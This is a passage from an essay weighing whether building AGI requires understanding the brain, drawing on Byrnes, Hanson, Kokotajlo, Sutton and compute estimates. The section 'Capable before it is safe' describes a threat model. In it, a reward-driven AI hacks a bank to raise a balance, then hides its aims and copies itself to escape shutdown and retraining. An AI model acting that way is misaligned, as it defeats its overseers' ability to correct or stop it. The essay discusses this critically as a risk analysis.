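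The word counts exaggerate the gap, but a real difference remains. Byrnes describes a fairer test, in which a general learning program gets the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience, including videos, books and virtual worlds, and then 30 hours of practice in a car. No known program would then drive as well as a person. The post's author conceded that some ideas are still missing, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing system could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving.

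That system, EfficientZero V2, comes from machine learning. It builds a model of its surroundings and uses it to try out actions before taking them. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15. It fell far short on others, such as Private Eye, where rewards are rare and the player must explore. It scored 100 on that game, against about 70,000 for a human. Another system, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, practising only inside its own model of the game. Byrnes objects that comparisons between machines and people should count imagined practice as practice, because people usually stop attending to the world while they rehearse something in their heads.

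Adam Marblestone, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, made the clearest proposal from neuroscience. According to the post, he suggested on Patel's podcast that the genome encodes a rich set of rewards, such as curiosity and responses to other people, which steer a child towards useful experience. Knowing those rewards could help engineers, but engineers already use simple curiosity rewards. A program called Agent57 used them to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari benchmark.

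### Learning after training

People keep learning throughout their lives. According to Fellous and colleagues, the brain updates its memories every day and consolidates them during sleep, with little damage to older ones. A language model's connection strengths normally stay fixed once training ends. If developers train it further, it tends to lose some of what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

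The model can still learn within a conversation. The LessWrong post notes that a leading model will often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after one example, and follow a codebase's conventions within a session. But this learning doesn't change the network, so it is no substitute for the months of practice a person needs to master a trade.

Fellous and colleagues propose borrowing two mechanisms from the brain for AI. One is neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine affect whole groups of neurons and could serve as a signal for when to learn. The other is a mix of connections that change quickly and slowly, so that new experience does not overwrite old knowledge. Terrence Sejnowski, a co-author, suggests that temporary changes in connection strength may sustain a train of thought for hours, but says that nobody knows how the brain does this.

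Machine learning has its own candidate, test-time training, which adjusts a network's connection strengths while the network is in use. According to the post, Tandon and colleagues achieved an effect in 2025 similar to what a language model does within a conversation. Nobody has yet shown that such methods can support years of learning in an open-ended job.

### Physical skill

Animals control their bodies in layers. Reflexes in the spinal cord act within milliseconds while the cortex plans much further ahead. Fellous and colleagues give the example of the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves. When a person puts on new glasses, the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, detects the blur and slowly corrects the reflex. Other circuits then learn the correction and apply it almost at once.

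Robots remain far behind. Patel writes that companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations without getting robots to perform complex, open-ended tasks. He adds that a person can learn to operate a humanoid robot by remote control within hours. The same body does better under a human operator, which suggests that the main problem is often the control software. But several workshop participants thought that sensors, especially for touch, were a serious limit too.

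The report recommends designing a robot's body and controller together, with layered control modelled on the nervous system. Neuroscience provides this overall structure, but many of the methods come from elsewhere. The report recommends established control engineering for the lower layers, which engineers can prove is safe, and neural networks for the upper layers, which need to be flexible.

For self-driving cars, the LessWrong post offers an explanation that doesn't involve neuroscience. Tesla's customers have driven about ten billion miles with its supervised driving software, but the car's computer has only 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters. The brain has several thousand times as many synapses. A larger onboard computer might therefore help more than another discovery about animals. However, Patel's objection to the argument from size applies here too,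 because extra parameters reduce the amount of data needed only up to a point.

### Energy use

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses roughly 3 megawatt-hours in its first 18 years. Zador and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, over 300 times as much. Companies now train on a far larger scale, and Patel describes their power use in gigawatts. But once a company has trained a model, it can run any number of copies, while every child has to learn from the beginning.

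The 2022 paper attributes the brain's energy efficiency partly to sparse signalling. Neurons in the cortex may fire less than once a second on average, and a silent neuron uses much less energy than a firing one. The brain also keeps memory and computation in the same place, while an ordinary computer uses energy to move data between them. Neuromorphic engineers build chips on these principles. But Fellous and colleagues acknowledge that common memory chips are poorly suited to the irregular access that brain-like signalling produces, so updating a network layer by layer may remain the best compromise. They think an AI supercomputer that runs on less than one kilowatt is more than 20 years away.

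Energy efficiency is a weak basis for the rate-limiting claim because it affects cost more than ability. An inefficient system can do everything an efficient one can if somebody pays for the electricity. Patel makes a similar argument about data. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent developer would not be worth training, but a company can spread the cost of training one model over billions of uses.

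### Something is missing, but from where?

A person can accept that these gaps exist without expecting neuroscience to fill them, as did the interviewee who looked to evolution and the body for what AI lacks. The brain proves that learning from little data is possible, but engineers might find a different method by experimenting on their own systems.

Byrnes thinks that present AI lacks a major algorithm. He guesses that, with the right one, a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI, so this gap makes him more worried about AI. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, sees the same gap and concludes that AGI is not close, because nobody knows how to fill it. The LessWrong post argues, against both, that most of the remaining pieces are already familiar from machine learning.

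The workshop's participants also disagree. Anthony Zador wants more research into how nature solved the problems that AI still struggles with. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist, says that today's language models will not lead to human-like AI, but predicts the first genuine examples by the mid-2030s. Stryker, who wants AI to have a proper model of the world, says that neurobiologists are "still clueless" about how the human brain represents symbols and other people's minds. He recommends robotics, because a robot working in the physical world must capture at least some of its time, space and causality.

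According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers work out how to learn from less data. He leaves open whether systems that learn so inefficiently could do this. If they could, companies might find the missing method without any new discovery about the brain.

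## The view that partial understanding of the brain is enough

Byrnes thinks that present AI lacks a major algorithm that the human brain uses, but he rejects the strict claim. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), he argued that engineers need only a small part of what neuroscientists want to know. He meant engineers building brain-like AGI, which uses learning principles similar to the brain's without copying its cells. They could take those principles from neuroscience or reinvent them.

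His argument has three steps. Brains probably do some useful things with circuits so tangled that, in practice, nobody will ever explain how they work. What a tangled circuit achieves can still be simple, because it helps an animal only by exploiting some regularity in the animal's surroundings, and people can identify that regularity. An engineer who knows what the circuit achieves can then write ordinary code that does the same thing. In Marr's terms, the engineer needs to know what the brain computes and some workable procedure for computing it, but doesn't need to explain most of the physical machinery.

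### Two circuits that resist explanation

Byrnes's first example is an electronic circuit that a computer designed by artificial evolution, described in Thompson (1996), *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*. Thompson used a chip whose logic gates can be rewired by loading a new configuration. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), the task was to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one without a clock or any external components. The computer tried many configurations on the chip itself, kept those that came closest to doing this, and varied them to make the next generation. After thousands of generations, the circuit could do the task.

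The circuit needed only 37 logic gates, which seems too few. Byrnes reports that some of its transistors did not work as on-off switches, and that parts of the circuit seem to have affected one another through electromagnetic fields or the power supply. The same design behaved differently on other chips of the same type. According to Elektor, some parts that looked unnecessary turned out to be essential. Thompson's paper was not meant to explain the circuit fully, and Byrnes guesses that a good physicist with enough time could get a vague idea of the main effects.

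Telling the two signals apart doesn't require solving these puzzles. In a thousandth of a second, a 1 kHz signal completes one cycle and a 10 kHz signal completes ten, so a short program that counts cycles can distinguish them.

The second example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons that controls rhythmic stomach movements in lobsters and crabs. Byrnes quotes a history of neuroscience, *The Idea of the Brain*, though he says he did not check its references. *The Idea of the Brain* reports that researchers have the cluster's wiring diagram and have spent decades recording from its cells and modelling them on computers, yet cannot fully explain how even small parts of it work. The same neuron can behave very differently in two animals, and cells change their composition and function over time. But the circuit's output is a rhythm, which Byrnes says he can produce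 with one line of code.

One line of code can produce a steady beat, but a lobster presumably needs a rhythm that changes with what it has eaten. Treating the code as a replacement for the circuit assumes that the beat is the part that matters.

Byrnes expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the nervous system of a microscopic worm with 100 neurons. To understand the worm completely, researchers would have to know every way its neurons help it survive and reproduce, including responses to situations that arise once in five generations. They could not tell those responses from accidental side effects. Human intelligence is a more definite target, because people can list abilities such as holding a conversation or inventing a tool. When a reader objected that he was using different standards, Byrnes agreed and added that any one named behaviour of the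 worm would be far easier to explain than human intelligence. The "infinitely easier" in his title therefore compares a limited task with an almost unlimited one.

### Hanson and the artificial ear

The economist Robin Hanson had argued along similar lines in *Signal Mappers Decouple* (2011, first titled "Signal Processors Decouple"), a post defending the idea of whole brain emulation. Hanson starts from the idea that a brain processes signals, so it must maintain a particular relation between its inputs and its outputs. Like any physical object, it also has a vast number of properties unrelated to those signals. If all of them affected the output, the brain would be hopelessly unreliable. He concludes that evolution must have kept the signals mostly separate from everything else, and that a copy needs to reproduce only the signals and how each part of the brain transforms them.

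As evidence, Hanson points out that people still think almost normally after a knock on the head, and that they can still do most of what most jobs require on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with the chemicals neurons use for signalling. He also mentions the 200,000 people who had artificial ears at the time. For practical purposes, these devices do most of what a natural ear does, without simulating its tissue or matching its output exactly.

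In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2011) argued that the ear is a bad example. Engineers could build an artificial ear because they knew what an ear is for and had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals with a microphone. Nobody has a comparable description of what the brain's parts are for. This is a strong objection to Hanson's example, and it also applies to Byrnes's two circuits, since in all three cases somebody knew the function before building the substitute.

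Lee's second argument now looks weak. Like Allen and Greaves, he said that knowing a system's parts is not enough. His example was proteins, chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes. He thought computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, an artificial neural network trained on known structures, predicted the shapes of many proteins with close to laboratory accuracy. It did so without simulating the physical process of folding, which supports Byrnes's point that an engineer can get a useful result without reproducing the mechanism.

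Lee objected less to Byrnes's view than to Hanson's. He wrote in reply to a reader that if strong AI ever came, people would build it by understanding the brain at a high level and then writing conventional software to do the same things.

Hanson and Byrnes also disagree about neurons. Hanson wants a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals, and expects those models to be fairly simple. In an interview in Horgan's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he said that nobody would need to know why the cells work together at higher levels. Byrnes expects the cells to be messy, with dozens of minor effects that evolution sometimes puts to use, and wants to understand the higher level instead. Thompson's circuit favours Byrnes's view, because it relied on the kind of stray physical effects that Hanson expects a good signal processor to shut out. But that circuit only had to work on the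 chip it evolved on, while brains have to work despite fevers, injuries and differences between individuals. They are probably more robust than Thompson's circuit as a result, though nobody knows by how much.

### Learning algorithms, learned content and drives

Byrnes answers Lee's objection by saying which functions an engineer needs. His 15-post series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, finished in 2022 and revised in January 2026, divides what happens in a brain into learning algorithms, the content they learn, and innate drives and reflexes.

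According to the second post, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, more than 90% of the human brain by volume starts out producing useless signals and becomes useful only by learning. This part includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Byrnes compares it to an artificial neural network whose connection strengths are random before training. Genes provide its learning rules and large-scale wiring. The rest of the brain, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth. It controls reflexes and sends reward signals to the part that learns. For example, a squirrel might get a reward for burying nuts and a person for gaining status.

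Engineers would have to discover the learning algorithms, but they could leave the learned content to training. In an earlier summary, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, Byrnes compared the knowledge engineers would need to knowing how to train a convolutional network. Many programmers can train one without being able to explain how it recognises a dog.

Byrnes expects the brain's learning algorithms to be fairly simple because they have to work on almost anything. People discovered quantum mechanics, for example, with brains that evolved long before anyone needed it. He can imagine a method doing this if it is based on general principles, such as that patterns recur or that things are made of other things, but not if it is a huge collection of special-purpose tricks. He grants that the brain's large-scale layout may be complicated, since one study identified 180 areas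 in the cortex, but he says engineers could copy it from published research. Some of the layout may also be unnecessary, since infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage and some people live independently and hold jobs without a cerebellum.

The hypothesis that most of the brain learns from scratch is controversial. Byrnes expects Steven Pinker and other evolutionary psychologists to disagree with it, because they think evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex. If they are right, engineers may have to understand many separate mechanisms instead of a few general ones. Evidence from newborns is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, since they may do the same at anything interesting, including flashing lights. Even a real ability in a newborn could come from the brainstem rather than the cortex,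 or from learning in the womb. Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from how well the hypothesis has helped him explain other facts about the brain, which is hard for anyone else to check.

He thinks engineers would still have to consider some innate drives. In the third post, *Two subsystems*, he says that a brain-like AGI would probably need curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to people and language. Otherwise it might spend all its time finding patterns in clouds. He thinks programmers could supply these drives fairly easily. Sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness seem less necessary, because some people who lack much of the usual social feeling can still plan, learn science and manipulate others.

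Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls Byrnes's division a remarkable synthesis. But its author proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many highly specific goals for training different parts of the cortex. If many of those goals are necessary for intelligence, engineers will have to understand many more drives than Byrnes expects.

### What the genome can hold

The small size of the human genome, which Kurzweil used against Allen, also gives some support to the idea of compact learning rules. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each pair has four possible forms and holds 2 bits, so the total is 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes.

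The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so a list that gave only the receiving neuron for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would fill about 460 terabytes, roughly 600,000 times the size of the genome. The genome must therefore supply rules for growing connections and for changing them with experience.

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that make up more than half of the brain's total. Even if the whole genome were used only to specify how these cells connect, it would hold only about an eighth of a bit for each. He thinks their exact connections are random within a small neighbourhood, in which case later circuits have to learn what the cells' signals mean. In experiments, genetically identical fruit flies had different connections in a similar part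 of their brains, which supports his view.

One objection is that a genome works only inside a developing organism. A fertilised egg already contains the machinery that reads genes, and the embryo's growth depends on chemistry, forces between tissues and signals from its surroundings. A programmer starts with none of this, so a program that did the same work might have to be much longer than 775 megabytes. The genome's size is therefore not an upper limit on the code an engineer would have to write. The objection does not support the idea of a complete wiring list, however, because the egg has no obvious place to store one either.

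The genome's 775 megabytes is also not small by a programmer's standards, since it would come to about 19 million lines of code at 40 characters a line, though much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. Neuroscientist Manuel Brenner uses a figure of 25 million bytes for the brain's design, close to Kurzweil's, according to Mind Matters' *A Neuroscientist on Why We Can Build Human-like Brains*. He also notes that a tomato has 7,000 more genes than a person, which is a reason not to judge how complicated an organism is by the size of its instructions.

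### Capable before it is safe

Byrnes thinks ignorance about the brain is a reason to worry more about AI causing human extinction, whereas Trötzmüller's sceptics took it as a reason to worry less about AI. If Byrnes is right about the division, engineers can make a machine intelligent without knowing how the brain produces kindness. The circuits behind social feelings may be very complicated, and a company would not need to understand them to have a working product. He therefore expects developers to build capable systems first and try to add concern for people later, if they can.

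Until then, they would choose rewards that are easy to program. Byrnes gives the example of an AI rewarded whenever a certain bank balance goes up. A weak system might earn money the way its programmers intended, but a more capable one might borrow it or hack into the bank. Programmers usually deal with bad behaviour by switching the system off, changing the reward and training it again. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that this stops working once an AI can plan well enough to treat the programmers' intervention as an obstacle. It could hide what it was trying to do and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to stop it.

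This does not show that a brain-like AGI would turn against people. Byrnes says that an AI seeks power only if it cares enough about future results, and that people have such preferences alongside others. He also thinks a safe reward may exist, though nobody has found one. His case for danger depends on developers failing to find one in time, which is partly a forecast about companies rather than a claim about brains.

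Byrnes does not count current language models as AGI. He says they are far from being able to found a company and grow it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. Almost no individual could do that either, and he is comparing AI with what groups of people can achieve. A model could fail his test and still qualify as AGI under a performance definition.

His deeper reason is that language models get most of their ability by imitating text that people wrote. Human societies invented language, science and a world economy without anyone to imitate, and he does not think any number of language models could do the same. He made this judgement in January 2026, and new systems can overturn it more easily than the rest of his case. Developers also train language models with rewards for correct answers, and a model that proves a new theorem has done more than repeat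 its training text. Such a proof would weaken the claim that models cannot go beyond what people already know, though it would not show that a model could run a company for years.

### How to tell which details matter

In 2020 Byrnes had a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" that researchers already vaguely understood how the cortex produces intelligence, and that this would lead to AGI within perhaps a few decades. He acknowledged that many neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take centuries, and that people far more knowledgeable than he was disagreed with him. He thinks these neuroscientists mean explaining every calculation and the cells that carry it out, which he agrees would take centuries. Some of them may mean that, but others may disagree with him because they doubt that anyone will soon find even the general principles.

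He currently forecasts that superintelligent brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could come sooner or later. This forecast is too loose to help much with planning, but it is enough to support his main point that nobody has good grounds for ruling out an early arrival.

The examples of the ganglion and the artificial ear are a good reason to reject the strict claim, because they show that full understanding is not always necessary. They do little to refute the rate-limiting claim. If every practical route to AGI needs the brain's learning algorithm, nobody can build AGI until someone discovers that algorithm in a laboratory or reinvents it. In Byrnes's view, the missing knowledge is much smaller than an understanding of the whole brain, but a small discovery can also take a long time.

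Nobody has a reliable way to tell in advance which details of the brain belong to that algorithm. Injuries and drugs offer clues, since a part that people can manage without is probably not essential. But an adult may manage without a part only because they have already used it to learn, or because another part has taken over its work. Byrnes recommends combining neuroscience with psychology and with knowledge of what useful algorithms look like. This narrows the search, but a researcher can still mistake an essential feature for a biological accident.

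The only conclusive test is to build a program without the details and see whether it works. If it does, the details were unnecessary. A failure is harder to interpret. One reader of Byrnes's 2020 post suggested that the cortex's algorithm might work poorly in a brain a hundred times smaller, just as GPT-2 could not do some things that its larger successor GPT-3 could. Researchers could therefore have the right algorithm and reject it because they tested it on too small a computer.

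## The view that AI can be built without neuroscience

Byrnes expects engineers to need the brain's learning algorithm, even if they reinvent it without studying brains. Others doubt that engineers need anything from the brain, and they point to evolution, the invention of the aeroplane, the history of AI research and the way developers now train their systems. These four arguments are about whether people can build AGI, or an AI with comparable effects on the world, and not about whether such a system would be dangerous.

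### Evolution as a precedent

Natural selection produced the human brain. Genes varied at random, animals with the more useful variants left more offspring, and after hundreds of millions of years one species could do mathematics. So a general intelligence can come into existence without anyone understanding how it works.

Like natural selection, training improves a system through a long series of small changes, and nobody has to know why a change helps. But natural selection acts on random variants, most of which die out, while the usual training method calculates whether strengthening or weakening each connection in a network would reduce the error, then adjusts all the connections together. For a network with a billion connections, this takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. Training also sets the connection strengths directly, whereas natural selection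 acts on genes, which build a brain that still has to learn. And engineers can choose what to reward, while natural selection favours only survival and reproduction.

Most of these differences favour the engineers, so one might expect them to succeed much faster than evolution did. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined two versions of this argument. The first is that evolution produced intelligence blindly, so the task cannot be extremely hard and clever engineers will probably manage it before long. The second is that engineers could simulate evolution itself on fast computers.

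Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power the simulation would need by counting neurons. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, they would have 10²⁴ in total, and Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals. To simulate that many neurons over a billion years of evolution, and finish within a year, a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons were. (Their own inputs appear to give about 10³⁴ for the lower end.) The fastest computer at the time could perform 10¹⁶. Leaving out mutations that always kill and contests between immune systems and parasites could greatly reduce the computation, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether by 5 orders of magnitude or 25. They doubted that it would be enough. AI companies are not trying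 to simulate evolution, so the figure is not an estimate of how much computing power they will need to build AGI.

Both versions also assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. The fact that it evolved on Earth does not show this, because anyone who can ask the question lives where evolution succeeded, however unlikely that was. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produced human-level intelligence, the inhabitants of that planet would still see that evolution had succeeded, just as they would if it succeeded almost everywhere. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

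Philosophers disagree about how strongly our own existence suggests that intelligence evolves easily. Under the "self-sampling assumption", people should reason as if they were a random pick from all observers of a certain kind. Every evolved observer sees that evolution produced intelligence, so this observation is no evidence that it did so easily. Under the "self-indication assumption", people should also treat their own existence as evidence that many observers exist. That makes it overwhelmingly likely that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers. A person who reasons this way would stay convinced even if all the other evidence favoured the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will find such a strong conclusion objectionable.

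Anyone who rejects the second assumption can still use evidence from animals that are not human ancestors, since people would exist whether or not those animals had become clever. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory and tool use, as did crows. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. So evolving a fairly clever animal from a simple nervous system is probably not very hard. However, nervous systems evolved only once, and no other living species has gone from a crow's abilities to a human's. Octopus brains may also work in a way that evolution could never have extended to human intelligence.

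The timing of evolution also suggests a limit on how many very improbable steps intelligence required. Suppose that it required several steps in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than a planet can support life. On the rare planets where all the steps happened in time, they would tend to be evenly spaced, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of the habitable period. Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left. Robin Hanson calculated that with seven such steps, only 21% of the successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. There were therefore probably not many more than seven, and very likely at most one of them happened in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

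Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution but doesn't defeat it. The argument works against the strict claim even if Earth was very lucky, because evolution still produced intelligence without understanding it. Luck matters more for the rate-limiting claim. If workable designs for intelligence are extremely rare, engineers who search without guidance may never find one, and the brain could be their only practical source of clues.

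### Birds and aeroplanes

Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), objects to arguments that transformative AI must be far off because the brain has some seemingly important property that took a long time to evolve and that nobody knows how to give to an AI. Allen and Greaves's complexity brake comes close to this kind of argument.

Kokotajlo answers that evolved things tend to be complicated and mysterious even when a simple design would do the job. He argues that human brains would look exactly as they do even if transformative AI required only a simple artificial network ten times the size of the brain. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and might not fit through the birth canal, so natural selection would favour specialised circuits that achieved the same in less space. A childhood ten times longer would supply more experience, but more children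 would die before they could reproduce, so instincts would be better. Some of the complexity may not serve intelligence, because a highly capable animal with no instincts might not reproduce. If he is right, the complexity of the brain is almost no evidence about whether a simple route to transformative AI exists, though he does not show that one does.

Kokotajlo cites flight as a precedent for building AI without understanding the brain. A sceptic in the late nineteenth century could have listed many things birds did that nobody could explain, such as soaring for great distances without flapping. According to an article he quotes, people who watched buzzards guessed that they were "sucking some mysterious essence of upness from the air". Engineers built aeroplanes anyway, and there is still no complete theory of flapping flight.

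Kokotajlo suspected that the early engineers' real problem was the lack of a strong, light engine. His graph plots the power-to-weight ratio of historical engines against the date, with a bar marking the ratio for bird muscle. Engines improved, and powered flight arrived at about the time they matched bird muscle. He guessed this before seeing any data, then looked up the Wright brothers' engine and hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect the rest.

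Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines. Many of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, which makes those engines look worse than they were, and the bar for muscle comes from a single species of bird. Kokotajlo thinks that correcting these problems would leave the picture much the same, and he is probably right. A more important limitation is that the graph covers only one invention. Kokotajlo says he would like to see a study of other cases in which people tried to build something that nature already had. Fusion power is a less encouraging precedent, because stars run on it and physicists understand the process well, but no commercial power station uses it yet.

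The story of the Wright brothers also supports the opposite conclusion. They watched how birds kept their balance, built wings that twisted in a similar way, and tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Zador and colleagues made a similar point in arguing that AI researchers should study animals. Kokotajlo replies that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, while engines determined the decade. In December 1903, Samuel Langley's aircraft fell into the Potomac River, even though its engine had roughly four times as much power for its weight as the Wrights' engine. The Wrights flew nine days later. A good engine was clearly not enough, but the two attempts were so close together that engines may still have determined the date. The graph doesn't show how long other inventors would have needed without the Wrights' work on control.

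Kokotajlo thinks that stronger engines would eventually have made up for any missing insight. He wrote that even a crude U-shaped craft with rotors on its tips and a low centre of gravity would have flown with engines a hundred times more powerful. He later admitted that a low centre of gravity does not keep such a craft upright. The mistake doesn't ruin his argument, but it concerned balance, which the Wrights had studied birds to understand.

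He argues that more power makes it easier to find a design that works. He does not claim that making a bad design bigger will make it work, since Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground with any engine. He also calls the case of flight weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. He accepts that an argument from the brain could succeed if it showed that AI needs a certain property and that engineers will not discover it soon after they have enough computation. He considers learning from little data one of the better candidates, though it did not convince him.

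The Wrights' example would not support the strict claim even if they could not have succeeded without birds. They needed to know how a bird balances, but not how its feathers grow or how its muscles turn food into movement. That is close to the partial understanding Byrnes recommends.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), drew a similar conclusion from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that general methods that can use more and more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. The cost of computation falls exponentially, but researchers tend to plan as if the amount available to them were fixed. So they build in their own knowledge, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and other researchers overtake them with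 simpler methods that use more computation.

Rich Sutton's first example in "The Bitter Lesson" is chess. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched through enormous numbers of possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with what they had learned from playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks that learned from data replaced early programs that looked for edges and simple shapes.

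Sutton picked these cases because they fit his argument, and he did not count cases where built-in knowledge worked better. His last example also fits less well than the others. He mentions that modern vision networks still build in convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole picture. The designers therefore kept one piece of knowledge about images, that an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

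A sceptic about AI can accept Sutton's "bitter lesson" without giving up on neuroscience. Sutton warns against building in "how we think we think", which is mostly introspection and expertise about particular tasks. He agrees with Allen and Greaves that the contents of a mind are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", but concludes that engineers should build only the methods by which a machine can discover that complexity for itself. If neuroscientists worked out how the brain learns, they would give engineers a method of this kind. The lesson is a good reason not to copy the content of a brain, but it does not rule out copying how the brain learns.

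More computation does not always help, either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found OpenAI's very large model GPT-4.5 disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. Each earlier GPT model had been about a hundred times larger than the last, but OpenAI did not continue this pattern with GPT-5. This is evidence against the idea that making a model bigger is always the best use of computation. It is weaker evidence against Sutton, who recommended search as well as learning. Since about 2024, companies have also used extra computation to let a model work on a problem for longer before it answers, which is closer to search than to making the model bigger.

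Sutton also has doubts about language models, but for a different reason. He told Patel in a 2025 interview that they imitate what people have written instead of learning from the results of their own actions. They use huge amounts of computation but also of human knowledge, so he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. People who quote *The Bitter Lesson* to show that today's methods only need more computation therefore claim more than its author does. Sutton also said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Zador and colleagues similarly believe that the abilities of animals are most of the problem.

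### Training in place of design

In 1950, Turing proposed building a childlike machine and teaching it, an early version of the idea that people could make a mind without designing it. He guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". An experimenter would teach one such machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped his method would be faster, because an experimenter who notices a weakness can often think of a change to correct it.

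Turing expected the teacher to know very little about what went on inside the machine, and AI developers are now in much the same position. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, admitted in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers do not understand how their own models work. They can describe the arithmetic a model performs, but they usually cannot explain why it produces one answer instead of another. Joseph Carlsmith wrote in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) that training turns computation and data into "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make".

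Language models are therefore a counterexample to the principle that nobody can build what they do not understand. Developers make working programs by rewarding them for good answers, a method that Allen's blacksmith could not use to make a jet engine. They still need to understand some things, including the training method, the general layout of the network and what counts as an error. Someone who thinks that understanding the brain must come first can reasonably reply that AGI needs a better training method, which only the brain has. But that argument calls for understanding one method, not the brain as a whole.

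Developers who cannot explain a model's answers also have trouble predicting what it will do in situations they have not tested, which makes it harder to control. This problem matters for serious harm as well as for human extinction, whether or not the model resembles a brain.

### A lifetime of computation

If computation can take the place of understanding, it is natural to ask how much would be needed. One way to estimate it is to treat a human life as a single training run. Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts about how much computation would be enough to match what the brain does. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would do, given the right software. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person of that age has used:

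10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train its model Grok 4. This was the largest estimate Epoch had published by September 2025, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). The estimate is 500 times the figure for a human life.

The ratio depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. Carlsmith found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible, and gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹. Dettmers regarded 10²¹ as a lower bound.

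| Estimate for the brain (operations per second) | Total over 10⁹ seconds | Training of Grok 4, in human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 10²² | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central estimate) | 10²⁴ | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of Carlsmith's range) | 10²⁶ | 5 |
| 10²¹ (Dettmers) | 10³⁰ | 0.0005 |

The estimate for Grok 4 is uncertain too. Epoch AI classes its records as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. If the true figure were 30 times lower, the training would still amount to about 17 lifetimes on Carlsmith's central estimate.

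Grok 4 cannot do everything that a 32-year-old can. So if Carlsmith is roughly right, something other than a shortage of computation is holding AI back. Perhaps the training method uses computation less efficiently than the brain does, the network is too small, or it learns from the wrong kind of data. This gives some support to the view that an important idea is missing. It also removes one reason to expect a long wait, because companies that find the idea will already have the computers to use it.

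The calculation covers only a person's lifetime, but a newborn already has a brain that evolved to learn. One could add the computation that evolution used. In a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra estimated this at about 10⁴¹ operations, far more than any training run. It was one of several comparisons in the report, known as biological anchors. The estimates for a single lifetime and for all of evolution differ by a factor of about 10¹⁷.

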